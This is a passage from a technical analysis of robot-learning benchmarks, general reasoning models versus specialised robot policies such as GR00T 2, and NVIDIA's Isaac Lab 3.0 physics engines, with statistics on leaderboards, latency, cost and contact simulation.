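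*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the widest range of difficulties. It divides its 42 simulated tasks into five groups: generalisation, memory, precision, long sequences and open-ended instructions. The generalisation tasks put up to 25 irrelevant objects on the table. In one memory task, the robot watches another arm put objects into a basket and then has to repeat the order. This would be hard for a policy that retains only a few seconds of video, as DreamZero does. But only six tasks test memory, so if every task counts equally, a model could fail all six and still score 86%.

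RoboDojo publishes its test layouts in three sets of 50 per task. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes letting a system gather experience on one set and reporting its score on another. This is a sensible precaution, because a score from the set the system had already practised on could reflect memorisation.

MolmoSpaces, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, uses more than 20,000 indoor scenes to test models that have not been trained on benchmark data. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay et al., 2026) found that slightly rewording an instruction, or starting the arm in a different pose, could cause large drops in success, especially for older VLAs. The ban on benchmark data still allows training on similar simulated data. Ai2 added its own model, MolmoBot, to the leaderboard after training it on 1.7 million simulated recordings, and the software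 that generated them is now part of the MolmoSpaces repository. MolmoBot may not have been trained on the test scenes, but its training included far more data from simulated houses than that of a model trained on physical robots.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Robot | Training on its data | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365 | 365 kitchen tasks, 50 in the test | One arm on a wheeled base | Yes, data supplied | Other rooms, two-armed work |
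| RoboLab | 120 pick-and-place tasks | One fixed arm in the published tests | No | Insertion, cloth, two-armed work |
| RoboDojo | 42 simulated, 18 physical | Two fixed arms in simulation | Yes, data supplied | Moving between rooms |
| MolmoSpaces | 8 types, such as picking, opening and navigating | Fixed and mobile robots | No | Fine assembly, long sequences |

The robots in RoboCasa365 and in RoboDojo's simulation have two-fingered grippers, so a high place on either leaderboard is no evidence of how well a model controls five-fingered hands like those that laid filter paper in NVIDIA's chemistry experiment.

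A model's score and rank can vary widely between benchmarks. On RoboCasa365, π0.5 averaged 16.9%, slightly behind GR00T N1.5. On RoboLab, it scored 28.0%, while the newer GR00T N1.6 scored 7.2% and failed all 170 attempts at the most complex tasks. On a simulated household benchmark from Ai2, π0.5 scored 10.3%. The GR00T models evidently did better against π0.5 where both could train on the benchmark's data, although Nasiriany and colleagues warn that computing budgets and training choices also affect such comparisons. Because the four benchmarks differ so much, placing in the top three on all of them would be much more impressive than winning one.

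### What "among the top three" means

Docca writes that GR00T 2 "currently ranks among the top three models" on the four benchmarks, counting all categories of VLAs and WAMs, and mentions "multiple leaderboard wins". The post gives no scores or exact places and does not name the models that did better. GR00T 2 presumably came first on at least two leaderboards and second or third on the others.

NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard gives some idea of what this requires. An undated version has no entry for GR00T 2, which proves little, because it may predate the launch and NVIDIA had paused submissions while it revised the process. These are some of the systems on it:

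| Place | System | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% |
| 2 | SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | 57.1% |
| 3 | Lakeside | "LWM", a separate category | 51.0% |
| 4 | BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% |
| 5 | Praxis-1 | WAM | 46.2% |
| 6 (tied) | FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 42.9% |
| 8 | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | WAM | 36.8% |
| 12 | DreamZero | WAM | 25.7% |
| 15 | GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 7.2% |

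GR00T 2 would have to beat Lakeside's 51.0% to enter the top three of the whole table, or 42.9% if only VLAs and WAMs count. Docca's wording could also mean that NVIDIA ranks each category separately. GR00T 2 would then only need to beat the third-best WAM, NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, at 36.8%. Even 36.8% is five times N1.6's score, so the claim implies a large improvement over the earlier GR00T models on any of these readings, provided the leaderboard had not changed much by November.

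Restricting the comparison to VLAs and WAMs excludes the three best systems in the table, as well as general reasoning models, for which 易 reports scores of 74.8% on RoboLab and 64.9% on RoboDojo. RoboDojo ranks such agents separately, and a system from the Chinese company Manifold AI was leading that ranking in October, according to 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*. The separation is reasonable for an engineer who needs a fast policy that runs on the robot, but misleading for anyone who wants to know which system completes the most tasks.

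Small differences in rank are also weak evidence that one model is better than another. BiMind v0.5 succeeded in 590 of 1,200 attempts and Praxis-1 in 555, a lead of about three percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about two points, so chance could easily explain the order. FLUX 3 Action shares sixth place with a system that had seven fewer successes.

Leaderboard places also change quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index. On 23 November, two weeks after the GR00T 2 launch, nine of the ten best policies in the index were less than three months old, and language models held the first two places. "Currently" in Docca's post refers to 9 November, so some of the rankings it gives may already have changed.

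NVIDIA also helps develop or run some of these benchmarks. Most of RoboLab's developers work at NVIDIA, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that NVIDIA staff run its tests. One of RoboCasa365's four developers is affiliated with both NVIDIA and the University of Texas. By contrast, a non-profit foundation maintains the RoboDojo leaderboard without commercial funding. There is no sign that NVIDIA has favoured its own models, and N1.6's poor result on RoboLab suggests that it hasn't. But a company that helps design a test knows which skills it rewards. The same concern would apply to the new open benchmarks that NVIDIA introduced with partners in Austin, if it uses them to promote its own models.

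### From a simulated score to a working robot

The best published evidence that simulated scores are informative comes from Kim and colleagues, who ran policies on both MolmoSpaces and equivalent physical tasks. Pearson's $R$, which measures how closely the paired simulated and physical scores follow a straight line, was 0.96. Spearman's $\rho$, which compares only the two rankings, was 0.98. A perfect match would give a value of 1 on either measure.

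These correlations are very high, but they probably apply to a narrow skill. Kim and colleagues report $R^2 \approx 0.92$ for picking up objects. Since 0.92 is the square of 0.96, the main result seems to come from picking alone. It does not show that simulation predicts physical success equally well for other tasks, such as opening doors.

A high correlation also leaves room for mistakes near the top of a leaderboard. If no policies tie, Spearman's formula is

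$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of policies and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of policy $i$. Suppose there are eight policies and the rankings agree except that two neighbours have changed places. Then the sum is 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/504 \approx 0.98$. The result is the same whether the two worst policies swapped or the two best. Weak and strong policies are easy to tell apart, and a few of each are enough to produce a high correlation. A buyer choosing among the top three needs to distinguish policies that are close together, and the correlation is least helpful there.

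Neither correlation depends on how high the success rates are. If every policy's success rate on a physical robot were exactly half its rate in simulation, both correlations would equal 1, but a model that succeeded in 80% of simulated attempts would succeed in only 40% of physical ones.

NVIDIA says RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's, which comes from tests on physical robots. *RoboArena* (2025) has evaluators at different sites compare policies in pairs, on a much wider range of tasks and places than one laboratory could arrange. It converts the results into Elo ratings, as in chess, so a policy gains more by beating a strong rival than a weak one. Docca's list for GR00T 2 leaves out RoboArena, where NVIDIA had claimed first place for GR00T N2. NVIDIA may not have entered the new model yet.

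Still, RoboLab's order does not hold in every physical test. The three policies in DreamZero's test of unfamiliar verbs on the Franka arm are also on RoboLab, in a different order:

| Policy | RoboLab, simulated | Franka arm, physical |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 7.5% |
| DreamZero | 25.7% | 22.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% | 12.5% |

π0.5 had the highest simulated score but came last on the physical robot. The two tests may have used different versions of the models, and the physical percentages could come from as few as 40 attempts, in which case N1.6 beat π0.5 by only two successes. DreamZero's lead over π0.5 is harder to dismiss. The most likely explanation for the reversal is the choice of tasks rather than a fault in the simulation, since RoboLab tests picking and placing, while the physical test required unfamiliar movements. A RoboLab ranking is therefore a better guide to physical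 pick-and-place than to unfamiliar movements such as untying a shoelace.

In the iWAM experiments, by contrast, the same design did better in simulation and in reality. But the better policy, which generated video first, beat Fast-WAM by so much that even a rough simulation would probably have shown the difference.

A robot can also have similar success rates in simulation and reality but fail for different reasons. For example, it might misunderstand the instruction in simulation but drop the object in reality. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) addresses this with 906 pairs of attempts on a small, inexpensive arm and its simulated copy, matched by task, instruction and objects. For some of the tasks, people classified every failure as one of understanding, grasping or placement. The comparison uses two copies of GR00T N1.6, one trained only on physical recordings and the other only in simulation. It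 therefore tests whether the whole process of training and testing gives similar results in both settings, not whether one policy keeps its score when it moves to a physical robot.

RoboDojo offers a more direct check, with 18 physical tasks on three kinds of robot. Lighting, layouts and scene-reset procedures are standardized, and developers can submit a policy over the internet. Chen and colleagues keep separate leaderboards for the simulated and physical tasks. Docca's post does not specify which leaderboard GR00T 2's place is on. A high place on the physical one would be much stronger evidence that the model works outside simulation.

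## Reasoning models as planners for robots and as rivals to robot models

General reasoning models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now beat specialised policies on some robot benchmarks, although their developers built them mainly for language, code and images. An engineer can connect such a model to a robot in two ways. In *planner-and-skill control*, the reasoning model decides what the robot should do next and a specialised policy makes the movements, which gives people a reason to use GR00T 2 or a similar policy. In *direct control*, the reasoning model chooses the movements itself, often by writing a program. This requires no specialised policy, so it could make GR00T 2 unnecessary.

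### How a planner works with GR00T 2

Docca lists "agent control" among GR00T 2's main features. An AI agent can call the model through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program uses to operate another. For a job like swapping an Ethernet cable, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The reasoning model looks at the camera images and the request, and divides the job into steps: unplug the old cable, put it in a tray, pick up the new one, plug it in.
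2. It sends GR00T 2 an instruction for one step through the API. It can also mark the right cable and the right socket on the image.
3. GR00T 2 predicts and carries out one action chunk after another until the step is over.
4. The reasoning model looks at new images and decides whether the step succeeded.
5. If it did, the reasoning model calls the next skill. If the cable has fallen on the floor, it can repeat the step, call a different skill or run a separate recovery program, and then return to the plan.

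Jim Fan showed several examples in his talk at CoRL. In one, Astra identified pieces of rubbish and gave GR00T 2 visual guidance for sorting them, according to 智东西's *机器人开始自己学技能，AI帮忙搞研发！具身智能迎来新拐点* (2026). In a chemistry experiment, Astra monitored GR00T 2's work through a tool called WAM Edit and stepped in when it needed correcting. In another demonstration, the robot fitted a part of a toy aeroplane the wrong way round, and an NVIDIA system called ASPIRE ran a recovery program.

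A reasoning model's visual guidance may be as valuable as its planning. GR00T 2 reportedly did far better on short tasks when the image had marks on it, and a reasoning model that can interpret the request and the scene can add those marks without a person's help.

Google DeepMind similarly offers separate models for planning and movement. Its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, acts as the agent and plans tasks that last several minutes.

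### Why recovery matters

If a robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time and one failure ruins the job, it completes about 60% of ten-step jobs and 36% of twenty-step jobs. 智东西 reports that Fan's team is working on jobs with more than 20 steps, lasting three to five minutes or longer, in which a humanoid walks and handles objects. Fan said accumulating errors make it very difficult for the robot to complete such jobs on its own.

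A planner can improve these odds considerably. Let $p$ be the chance that a step succeeds and $q$ the chance that, after a failure, the planner notices it and gets everything ready for another try. With one retry allowed, the chance of completing the step becomes

$$p + (1-p)\,q\,p.$$

If $p = 0.95$ and the planner catches and repairs every failure, the success rate per step is 0.9975, and the robot completes a ten-step job about 98% of the time.

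Planners do miss failures, however. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, cites a test of thirteen automatic failure detectors based on vision-language models. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of how often it recognised successes and how often it recognised failures. The table uses 77% as an illustrative value for $q$.

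| | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 60% | 36% |
| One retry, 77% of failures caught and repaired | 87% | 76% |
| One retry, all failures caught and repaired | 98% | 95% |

The formula leaves out false alarms. A planner that mistakes a properly seated plug for a loose one may pull it out again.

NVIDIA tested recovery on a physical task in which a robot assembled three kinds of toy, with 100 attempts at each. 易 reports that GR00T 2 alone succeeded 71 to 84 times, depending on the toy, and 97 to 98 times with a reasoning model to plan, check and recover. Even the smallest possible improvement, from 84 to 97, is more than three times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The reasoning model apparently prevented between 81% and 93% of failures.

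A result of 97 out of 100 is consistent with a true success rate of about 91% to 99%. The robot might therefore fail as rarely as once in 100 toys or as often as once in 11, which would matter a great deal to a factory. A robot that finishes 97 toys but spends five minutes repairing some of them may also be less useful despite its high score, and the source doesn't report how long the recoveries took.

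### Reasoning models that control the robot themselves

Language models have been used in robotics for years, usually in a limited role. Li and colleagues describe an early system, SayCan, in which a language model scored each skill on a fixed list by how well its description fitted the request. A second, learned score estimated whether the skill could succeed in the current situation, and the robot carried out the skill with the best combined score. GPT-4 could already produce paths for a robot's gripper without robot training, but *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) notes that it needed separate models to find the objects.

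OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra reviewed each painting and adjusted its strokes for the next one. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) calls the result after several tries astonishingly good.

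A reasoning model can control a robot arm by producing movements as numbers. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra received images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, along with the measured state of both arms. Before the test, Astra wrote its own program for sending commands to the arms 30 times a second. During the test, it submitted one to three seconds of movement at a time, then looked at the result before planning the next movement.

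Alternatively, the model can write a program for the task. Engineers give it a few functions, such as one that moves the gripper to a given point and one that locates an object in the images. The model combines these in a program, runs it, looks at what happened and revises it. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put a coffee pot on a stove. The gripper closes on empty air because the program aimed at the middle of the pot. The model finds the error, makes the handle the target, tries again from 50 starting positions and saves the fix for later tasks.

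ASPIRE works this way. In tests on LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark that alters LIBERO's scenes, a tool for recording and rerunning attempts and a library of saved skills together raised its success rate from 14% to 62%. Searching through many variants of the programs added another 10 percentage points. Docca uses the term *agentic robotics* for the wider approach, in which AI agents write human-readable code for robots, and links to an analysis of how coding agents tackle robot tasks. The analysis is by Dexmate, a robot maker and NVIDIA partner.

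### How well Astra and Fable 5.2 do on benchmarks

In October 2026 J. X. Yang, A. Khetan and S. Zhang of NVIDIA published *Astranomy*, which evaluated Astra as a robot policy on RoboLab-120, the benchmark of simulated pick-and-place tasks. 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, reports that Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 66.3% when it produced the movements directly. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by other researchers, reports somewhat lower scores.

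| System on RoboLab-120 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Astra with Codex (*Astranomy*) | 74.8% |
| Astra, ten times the standard budget (*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*) | 69.2% |
| Astra, movements produced directly (*Astranomy*) | 66.3% |
| Astra, standard budget (*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*) | 57.1% |
| Best specialised policy | 51.0% |
| π0.5 | 28.0% |

Astra's lowest score is higher than the best specialised policy's. But Astra's scores vary by almost 18 points depending on the software around it and how much computation it is allowed, so a figure like 74.8% measures the whole system rather than the model alone.

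On 9 November, the day NVIDIA presented GR00T 2, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. According to 易, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the 42 simulated two-armed tasks of RoboDojo, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 29.8% for Astra. Anthropic ran these tests itself and says the new model does better than most policies trained specifically for robots. It also released videos of Fable 5.2 using physical robots to handle a Rubik's cube, unscrew bottle caps and paint, but gave no success rates.

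Comparisons on RoboDojo need care because agents may receive different information, and a model that knows how it will be scored has an advantage. According to *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), an earlier agent that controlled the robot directly received a description of each task and the stages by which the benchmark scores it. The paper's own agent received no such descriptions.

### The dispute over specialised models

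In his talk, Fan asked whether roboticists still need specialised models if a general one can control a robot. He answered that they should build movement skills that a robot can easily learn from demonstrations and a reasoning model can easily steer. 智东西 quotes him as saying that everything will become a skill, and that frontier language models have made robotics easier to enter and raised the limit of what robots can do. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this answer because GR00T 2 is meant to provide such skills, but there is also independent evidence for it.

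Demonstrations, for example, seem to be less useful to a general model. *VICTR* found that, in its own system, they helped Astra less than they helped π0.5. It suggests that Astra might benefit more from a record of its own attempts and whether they succeeded. If demonstrations are generally less useful to general models, a person who can easily show a robot what to do but would struggle to explain it is better off with a specialised policy.

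The counterargument is that a general model needs no robot data. GR00T 2 required more than 400,000 hours of recordings and still fails most attempts at new tasks without a demonstration. Astra and Fable 5.2 get their scores on RoboLab and RoboDojo from abilities their developers were going to improve anyway.

### Speed and cost

Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds per inference in *Astranomy*, which *LEASH* (2026) puts at about 285 times π0.5's delay. GR00T 2 Turbo takes about 124 milliseconds, so it could make about 150 predictions in the time Astra makes one. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) mentions a BMW production line where a robot has 37 seconds to load each part. Astra would take about that long to make two inferences.

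Simulated benchmarks can hide this problem because the simulation may pause while waiting for the model's response. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) had Astra control a simulated robot's walking for 30 seconds of simulated time. This took 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each. The simulation was paused for more than two and a half hours in total, and a physical robot would have fallen over early in that wait.

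*Roboclock* (2026) is a benchmark that can count a model's thinking time. When it did, Astra's success rate fell from 19.0% to 3.0%, while that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 18.2% to 8.2%. General models evidently differ enough in speed to change their ranking.

Waiting does less harm when nothing in the scene moves, but it still slows the work. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that Astra needed an average of 28 minutes per attempt on RoboDojo, more than ten times as long as a family of specialised policies, though the test settings were not fully comparable. 数智前线 describes one case in which Astra took four hours and $55 to put a pen in a pen holder.

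The slowness of general models matters less when the robot has to repeat a task. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an agent needed 72 minutes of thinking to work out how to operate an air fryer, then saved its solution as a program. The next run needed 18 seconds of computing, and four further runs without supervision needed 18 to 23 seconds. The robot's movement took about another two and a half minutes. In such cases, the long thinking is needed only once, much like post-training GR00T 2. It is less clear how well a saved program works when the fryer is a different model or stands somewhere else.

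Combining a reasoning model with a robot model also saves time and money. *RoboThink* (2026) uses LIBERO tasks in which the arm's commands could drift to compare agents working alone with an agent that reasons while a specialised policy controls the arm.

| | Agent alone | Agent with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success, Claude Opus 5.5 | 53–58% | 84–87% |
| Success, Astra | 78–84% | not given |
| Median time per success | 2.1–2.3 minutes | 55 seconds |
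| Success within one minute | 0–1% | 53% |
| Success within two minutes | 22–37% | 77% |
| Cost per attempt, Opus 5.5 | $0.52 | $0.13 |

With five minutes per attempt, Astra alone nearly caught up with RoboThink, at 81% compared with 86%. The specialised policy therefore mainly added speed in this test, at least when the agent was as capable as Astra. At a thousand attempts a day, the fees for Opus 5.5 would be $520 without the policy and $130 with it. These figures exclude the upfront cost of collecting the robot data and training the policy.

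Planning also adds delay. In RoboThink, the robot waits 8.2 seconds during each call to the agent. At that speed, a planner that checked GR00T 2's work after every step of a ten-step job would add more than 80 seconds.

### Precision and touch

数智前线 reports that Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece in only 2 of 20. Both tasks require understanding a simple request and finding an object, so understanding is unlikely to explain the difference. The block can be several centimetres off and still land in the bowl, while the puzzle piece has to be almost exactly in place. GR00T 2 has reached 88 to 96% on three precise insertion tasks, but only after reinforcement learning on those tasks.

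Touch is harder to assess. 数智前线 counts it among Astra's strengths, and a reasoning model can interpret a force reading and conclude that the gripper is holding nothing. But the model reacts too slowly to catch a slipping object, which would hit the floor many seconds before the next command. The Galbot Team found that Astra struggled to coordinate finger contacts when moving an object within a robot hand. With help from a specialised policy, the same kind of hand succeeded in five of ten attempts at manipulation tasks.

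GR00T 2, which learned mostly from video, has no proven sense of touch either. Its advantage is that it can react to camera images several times a second.

When a task depends on understanding or memory rather than delicate movement, using a specialised policy can lower the success rate. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tested Astra on simulated tasks that require the robot to count, keep track of hidden objects or repeat what it has seen. Astra controlled the gripper directly and succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts, or 92.1%. The best learned policy on the benchmark's leaderboard succeeded in 60.8%, and another research group's system that used Astra only as a planner succeeded in 79.1%. The two Astra systems differ in other ways too, so direct control may not account for the whole 13-point gap. Still, the result is a clear counterexample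 to the idea that planner-and-skill control is always better.

An unreliable skill also makes a planner's job harder. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* leaves specialised policies out of its agent's tools because the same call to a policy may work on one attempt and fail on the next. When a program written with ordinary movement functions fails, the agent can look for the faulty line, but it can't do this with a neural network.

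However, a general model can greatly improve a weak policy by supervising it, without further training. 数智前线 reports that success rose from 5.83% to 25.83% when Astra reviewed a VLA's proposed movements before the robot carried them out. This is still a low score, and direct control may well do better on some of the same tasks, but it shows that a general model can be useful even to a company that has already invested in its own policy.

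### How fast general models are improving

In August 2025, Ilie, Freeman and Troy at Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could carry out a set of tasks with a robot dog on its own. The model got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Anthropic reports that later general models can, on a good run, write their own tools and walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze. On Anthropic's own set of robot tests, the combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found that its models could not control humanoids without a pretrained policy. NVIDIA designed GR00T 2 Turbo and its whole-body controller to do that job.

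Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on RoboDojo. If general models keep improving at a similar rate, any advantage GR00T 2 has today may not last long. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, has said that his biggest mistake was not believing in AI enough, and he predicts that GPT-7 could largely solve robot control. However, specialised models have also improved quickly, and a higher success rate does not necessarily make a general model faster. Its response time depends on its size, how much it reasons and its distance from the robot. Developers can reduce all three, but doing so often reduces accuracy.

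OpenAI has reorganised its robotics work around general models. In *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Fortune, 13 November), Shao (2026) reported that the company had closed its stand-alone robotics team. The researchers joined the main research team under Mark Chen, and the applied and hardware staff joined a larger organisation under Greg Brockman. OpenAI had booked a booth at CoRL that week, but Shao found it empty.

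OpenAI told Fortune that the change was meant to speed up its robotics work. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build robot models on video generators such as Sora, which have to learn something about how the physical world behaves. They then found they could apply Astra and other general models directly. OpenAI therefore moved away from an approach very similar to that of GR00T 2, which NVIDIA built on its Cosmos video models. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the reorganisation as a sign that OpenAI no longer regards robotics as a special problem.

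The decision is weaker evidence than it may seem. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, is preparing for a possible stock-market listing and has dropped Sora to focus on fewer products. It also closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, then rebuilt one in 2024. It is still developing a humanoid, which it hopes to show in public in 2027.

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, gives a reason to expect specialists to keep a role. Companies working in factories collect physical data about those sites that general datasets can't reproduce. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, reports this argument and adds that a robot controlled from a remote data centre depends on its network connection. GR00T 2 Turbo can run on the robot itself.

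General models might also take over building specialised ones. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents trained policies on physical robots with little human help, and the policies reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as fastening a zip tie. If this works more widely, factories could keep using fast, specialised policies but need fewer companies to develop them.

### Which measurements would decide it

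The most useful test would run the same tasks on the same physical robot with a general model alone, GR00T 2 alone, and GR00T 2 with the general model as its planner. The tasks should include precise insertion and moving objects, because tidying a table where nothing moves gives a slow model an unrealistic advantage. Each attempt should have a time limit taken from real work, such as BMW's 37 seconds, and the limit should include the models' computing time.

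Researchers would also have to count the full cost of each success. For GR00T 2, this includes demonstrations, post-training and the robot's onboard computer, and for a general model it includes the fees for every call. *JustRUA* (2026) sets a good example by comparing several ways of connecting Astra to a robot on the same tasks, with a single measure of cost. A general model may be cheaper for a job that a robot does once, but GR00T 2 may be cheaper if the robot repeats the job 100,000 times.

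Researchers would need to repeat the test with each new general model to learn whether specialised models will remain useful. If adding GR00T 2 raised success within the time limit by 40 points this year but by only 5 points with next year's reasoning models, most robot makers would have little reason to keep training their own policies.

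## Isaac Lab 3.0 and interchangeable physics engines

GR00T 2 needed reinforcement learning before it could insert parts precisely, and this training is usually much cheaper in simulation than on a physical arm. Isaac Lab is NVIDIA's software for training robots in simulation. In version 3.0, engineers can run the same training task on either of two physics engines, PhysX or Newton. NVIDIA developed Newton with partners, partly to simulate the delicate contact involved in handling gears, plugs and cables.

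### One training run

Suppose an engineer wants a Franka arm to open a cabinet drawer, one of the ready-made tasks in Isaac Lab. She specifies what the policy observes, which movements it controls, what earns a reward and when an attempt ends. The training then goes roughly as follows:

1. Isaac Lab copies the arm and the cabinet thousands of times in the memory of a graphics chip. Let's say it makes 4,096 copies.
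2. Each copy produces an observation, a list of numbers such as the joint angles and the distance from the gripper to the handle.
3. The policy processes all 4,096 observations together and outputs an action for each arm, such as a set of target joint angles.
4. The physics engine computes what happens in every copy over the next fraction of a second.
5. Isaac Lab calculates the rewards. An arm might earn a little for approaching the handle and much more for pulling the drawer open. Copies that succeed or run out of time start again.
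6. After a few dozen rounds, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy, and the arms practise with the new version.

If the simulated arms move at normal speed, they gain about 170 days of practice in an hour.

The usual algorithm for the last step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each action $a_t$, it estimates an advantage $A_t$, which is how much better the attempt went than the policy normally does from that situation. It then compares how likely the action is under the new policy and the old one:

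$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}.$$

PPO adjusts the policy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\big],$$

where "clip" keeps the ratio between the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the policy gains nothing by making a successful action more than 20% likelier in one update. A few lucky attempts therefore can't change it too much.

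When training is finished, the engineer copies the policy to the physical arm, whose sensors supply the observations. This works only if those sensors can measure everything the policy relies on. Earlier versions of Isaac Lab made it easy to train a policy that relied on unavailable measurements. According to the migration guide, the old simulated inertial sensor reported a robot's position and velocity, which a real one can't measure directly. In 3.0, the sensor with that name reports only the rate of rotation and the acceleration, including the effect of gravity.

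### The same task on two engines

Isaac Lab organises the training, while Isaac Sim is a larger simulator with realistic cameras, other sensors and tools for building and testing scenes. Both rely on a physics engine to compute motion. PhysX is NVIDIA's established engine. Newton is a newer open-source project founded by NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research. Version 1.0 of Newton came out in March 2026.

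In Isaac Lab 2, the code for robots and objects was closely tied to PhysX. In 3.0, the engineer describes a robot through a common interface, and Isaac Lab loads the code that matches the chosen engine. Printing works in a similar way, with a different driver for each printer behind the same print command. Using the options in Isaac Lab's *Reinforcement Learning Workflows*, the engineer could train the drawer policy on each engine by changing the last word of the command:

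```
./isaaclab.sh train --rl_library rsl_rl --task Isaac-Franka-Cabinet-v0 physics=physx
./isaaclab.sh train --rl_library rsl_rl --task Isaac-Franka-Cabinet-v0 physics=newton_mjwarp
```

NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* states that everything above the physics layer stays identical. The basic task does, but the engines need different settings, and a task without Newton settings won't start on Newton. Isaac Lab's *Supported Features* warns that stiff contacts can behave differently on the two engines, so engineers should expect to retune them.

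In the migration guide's sample code, the PhysX version of the task randomises the robot's surface properties when training starts, but the Newton version does not. An engineer who followed that pattern would train the Newton policy on less varied friction, and might then blame the engine if the policy did badly on a physical robot.

The following comparison combines the migration guide and feature list with Isaac Lab's *Physics Backends*. It describes the beta in mid-2026.

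| | PhysX | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Stable, the default | Beta |
| Main solver | TGS | MuJoCo-Warp |
| Needs Isaac Sim | Yes | No |
| Can compute gradients | No | Yes |
| Surface grippers, such as suction cups | Yes | No |
| Training several agents together | Yes | Not yet |

Gradients measure how a small change in a force or a material would change the outcome. In principle, a learning algorithm could use them to improve a policy directly, with less trial and error. Mittal and colleagues named this as one of Newton's attractions while the integration was still being prepared.

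The finished version of 3.0 has probably closed some of the gaps. The Isaac Lab beta from June used Newton 1.2.1, while NVIDIA's *Release notes* for Isaac Sim 6.2 list Newton 1.6.1. NVIDIA's current product page also lists combining several Newton solvers as a main feature of Isaac Lab. But PhysX is still the default in Isaac Sim 6.2. That release also adds a skill that helps AI agents convert scenes from PhysX to Newton, which suggests that switching engines sometimes takes more than changing one word.

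Even someone who prefers one engine can use the other to test a policy. If a policy trained on Newton fails on PhysX, it may have learned to exploit a quirk of Newton that no physical robot shares. Isaac Lab's *Newton Backend* reports that the developers successfully transferred policies between the two engines in both directions. Passing this test is encouraging but does not guarantee success on a robot, because both simulations may leave out the same thing, such as play in the gears.

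### What the solver computes at a contact

Newton's main solver, MuJoCo-Warp, is a version of Google DeepMind's MuJoCo engine for graphics chips. At each time step, it finds where bodies touch and then computes how they accelerate. Let $a_0$ be the accelerations that the robot and the objects would have if nothing touched. In simplified form, MuJoCo chooses

$$a = \arg\min_x \; \tfrac12\,(x-a_0)^\top M\,(x-a_0) + s\big(Jx - a_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

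The matrix $M$ contains the masses and inertias, and $J$ converts the accelerations of the joints and objects into accelerations at the contacts. The target $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the acceleration that would push overlapping surfaces apart, and $s$ is a penalty for missing that target. The first term keeps the motion close to what it would be without contact, and the second resists overlap and slipping. Contacts in MuJoCo are therefore slightly soft, as if very stiff springs separated the surfaces.

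Friction limits the sideways force $f_t$ at a contact to the friction coefficient $\mu$ times the pressing force $f_n$:

$$\|f_t\| \le \mu f_n.$$

A gripper whose two fingers each press with 10 newtons on a surface with a friction coefficient of $\mu = 0.5$ can hold an object weighing up to 10 newtons, or just over one kilogram. If the simulated coefficient is 0.6 and the real one is 0.4, the policy may learn a grip that is too weak and drop the object.

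### Why gears and connectors are harder than walking

If a walking robot's foot lands a centimetre from its predicted position, the next step can correct the error. Inserting a plug into a socket leaves much less room for error. If the socket is 0.1 mm wider than the plug and the plug is already 10 mm deep, the plug can tilt by only about $0.1/10 = 0.01$ radians, or 0.6 degrees, before it touches both sides. Friction at those two points can jam it. A simulation error far too small to affect walking can therefore determine whether the plug slides in or sticks.

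NVIDIA's sample settings for two Franka arm tasks, reaching for a point and picking up a cube, show how much more computation contact can require.

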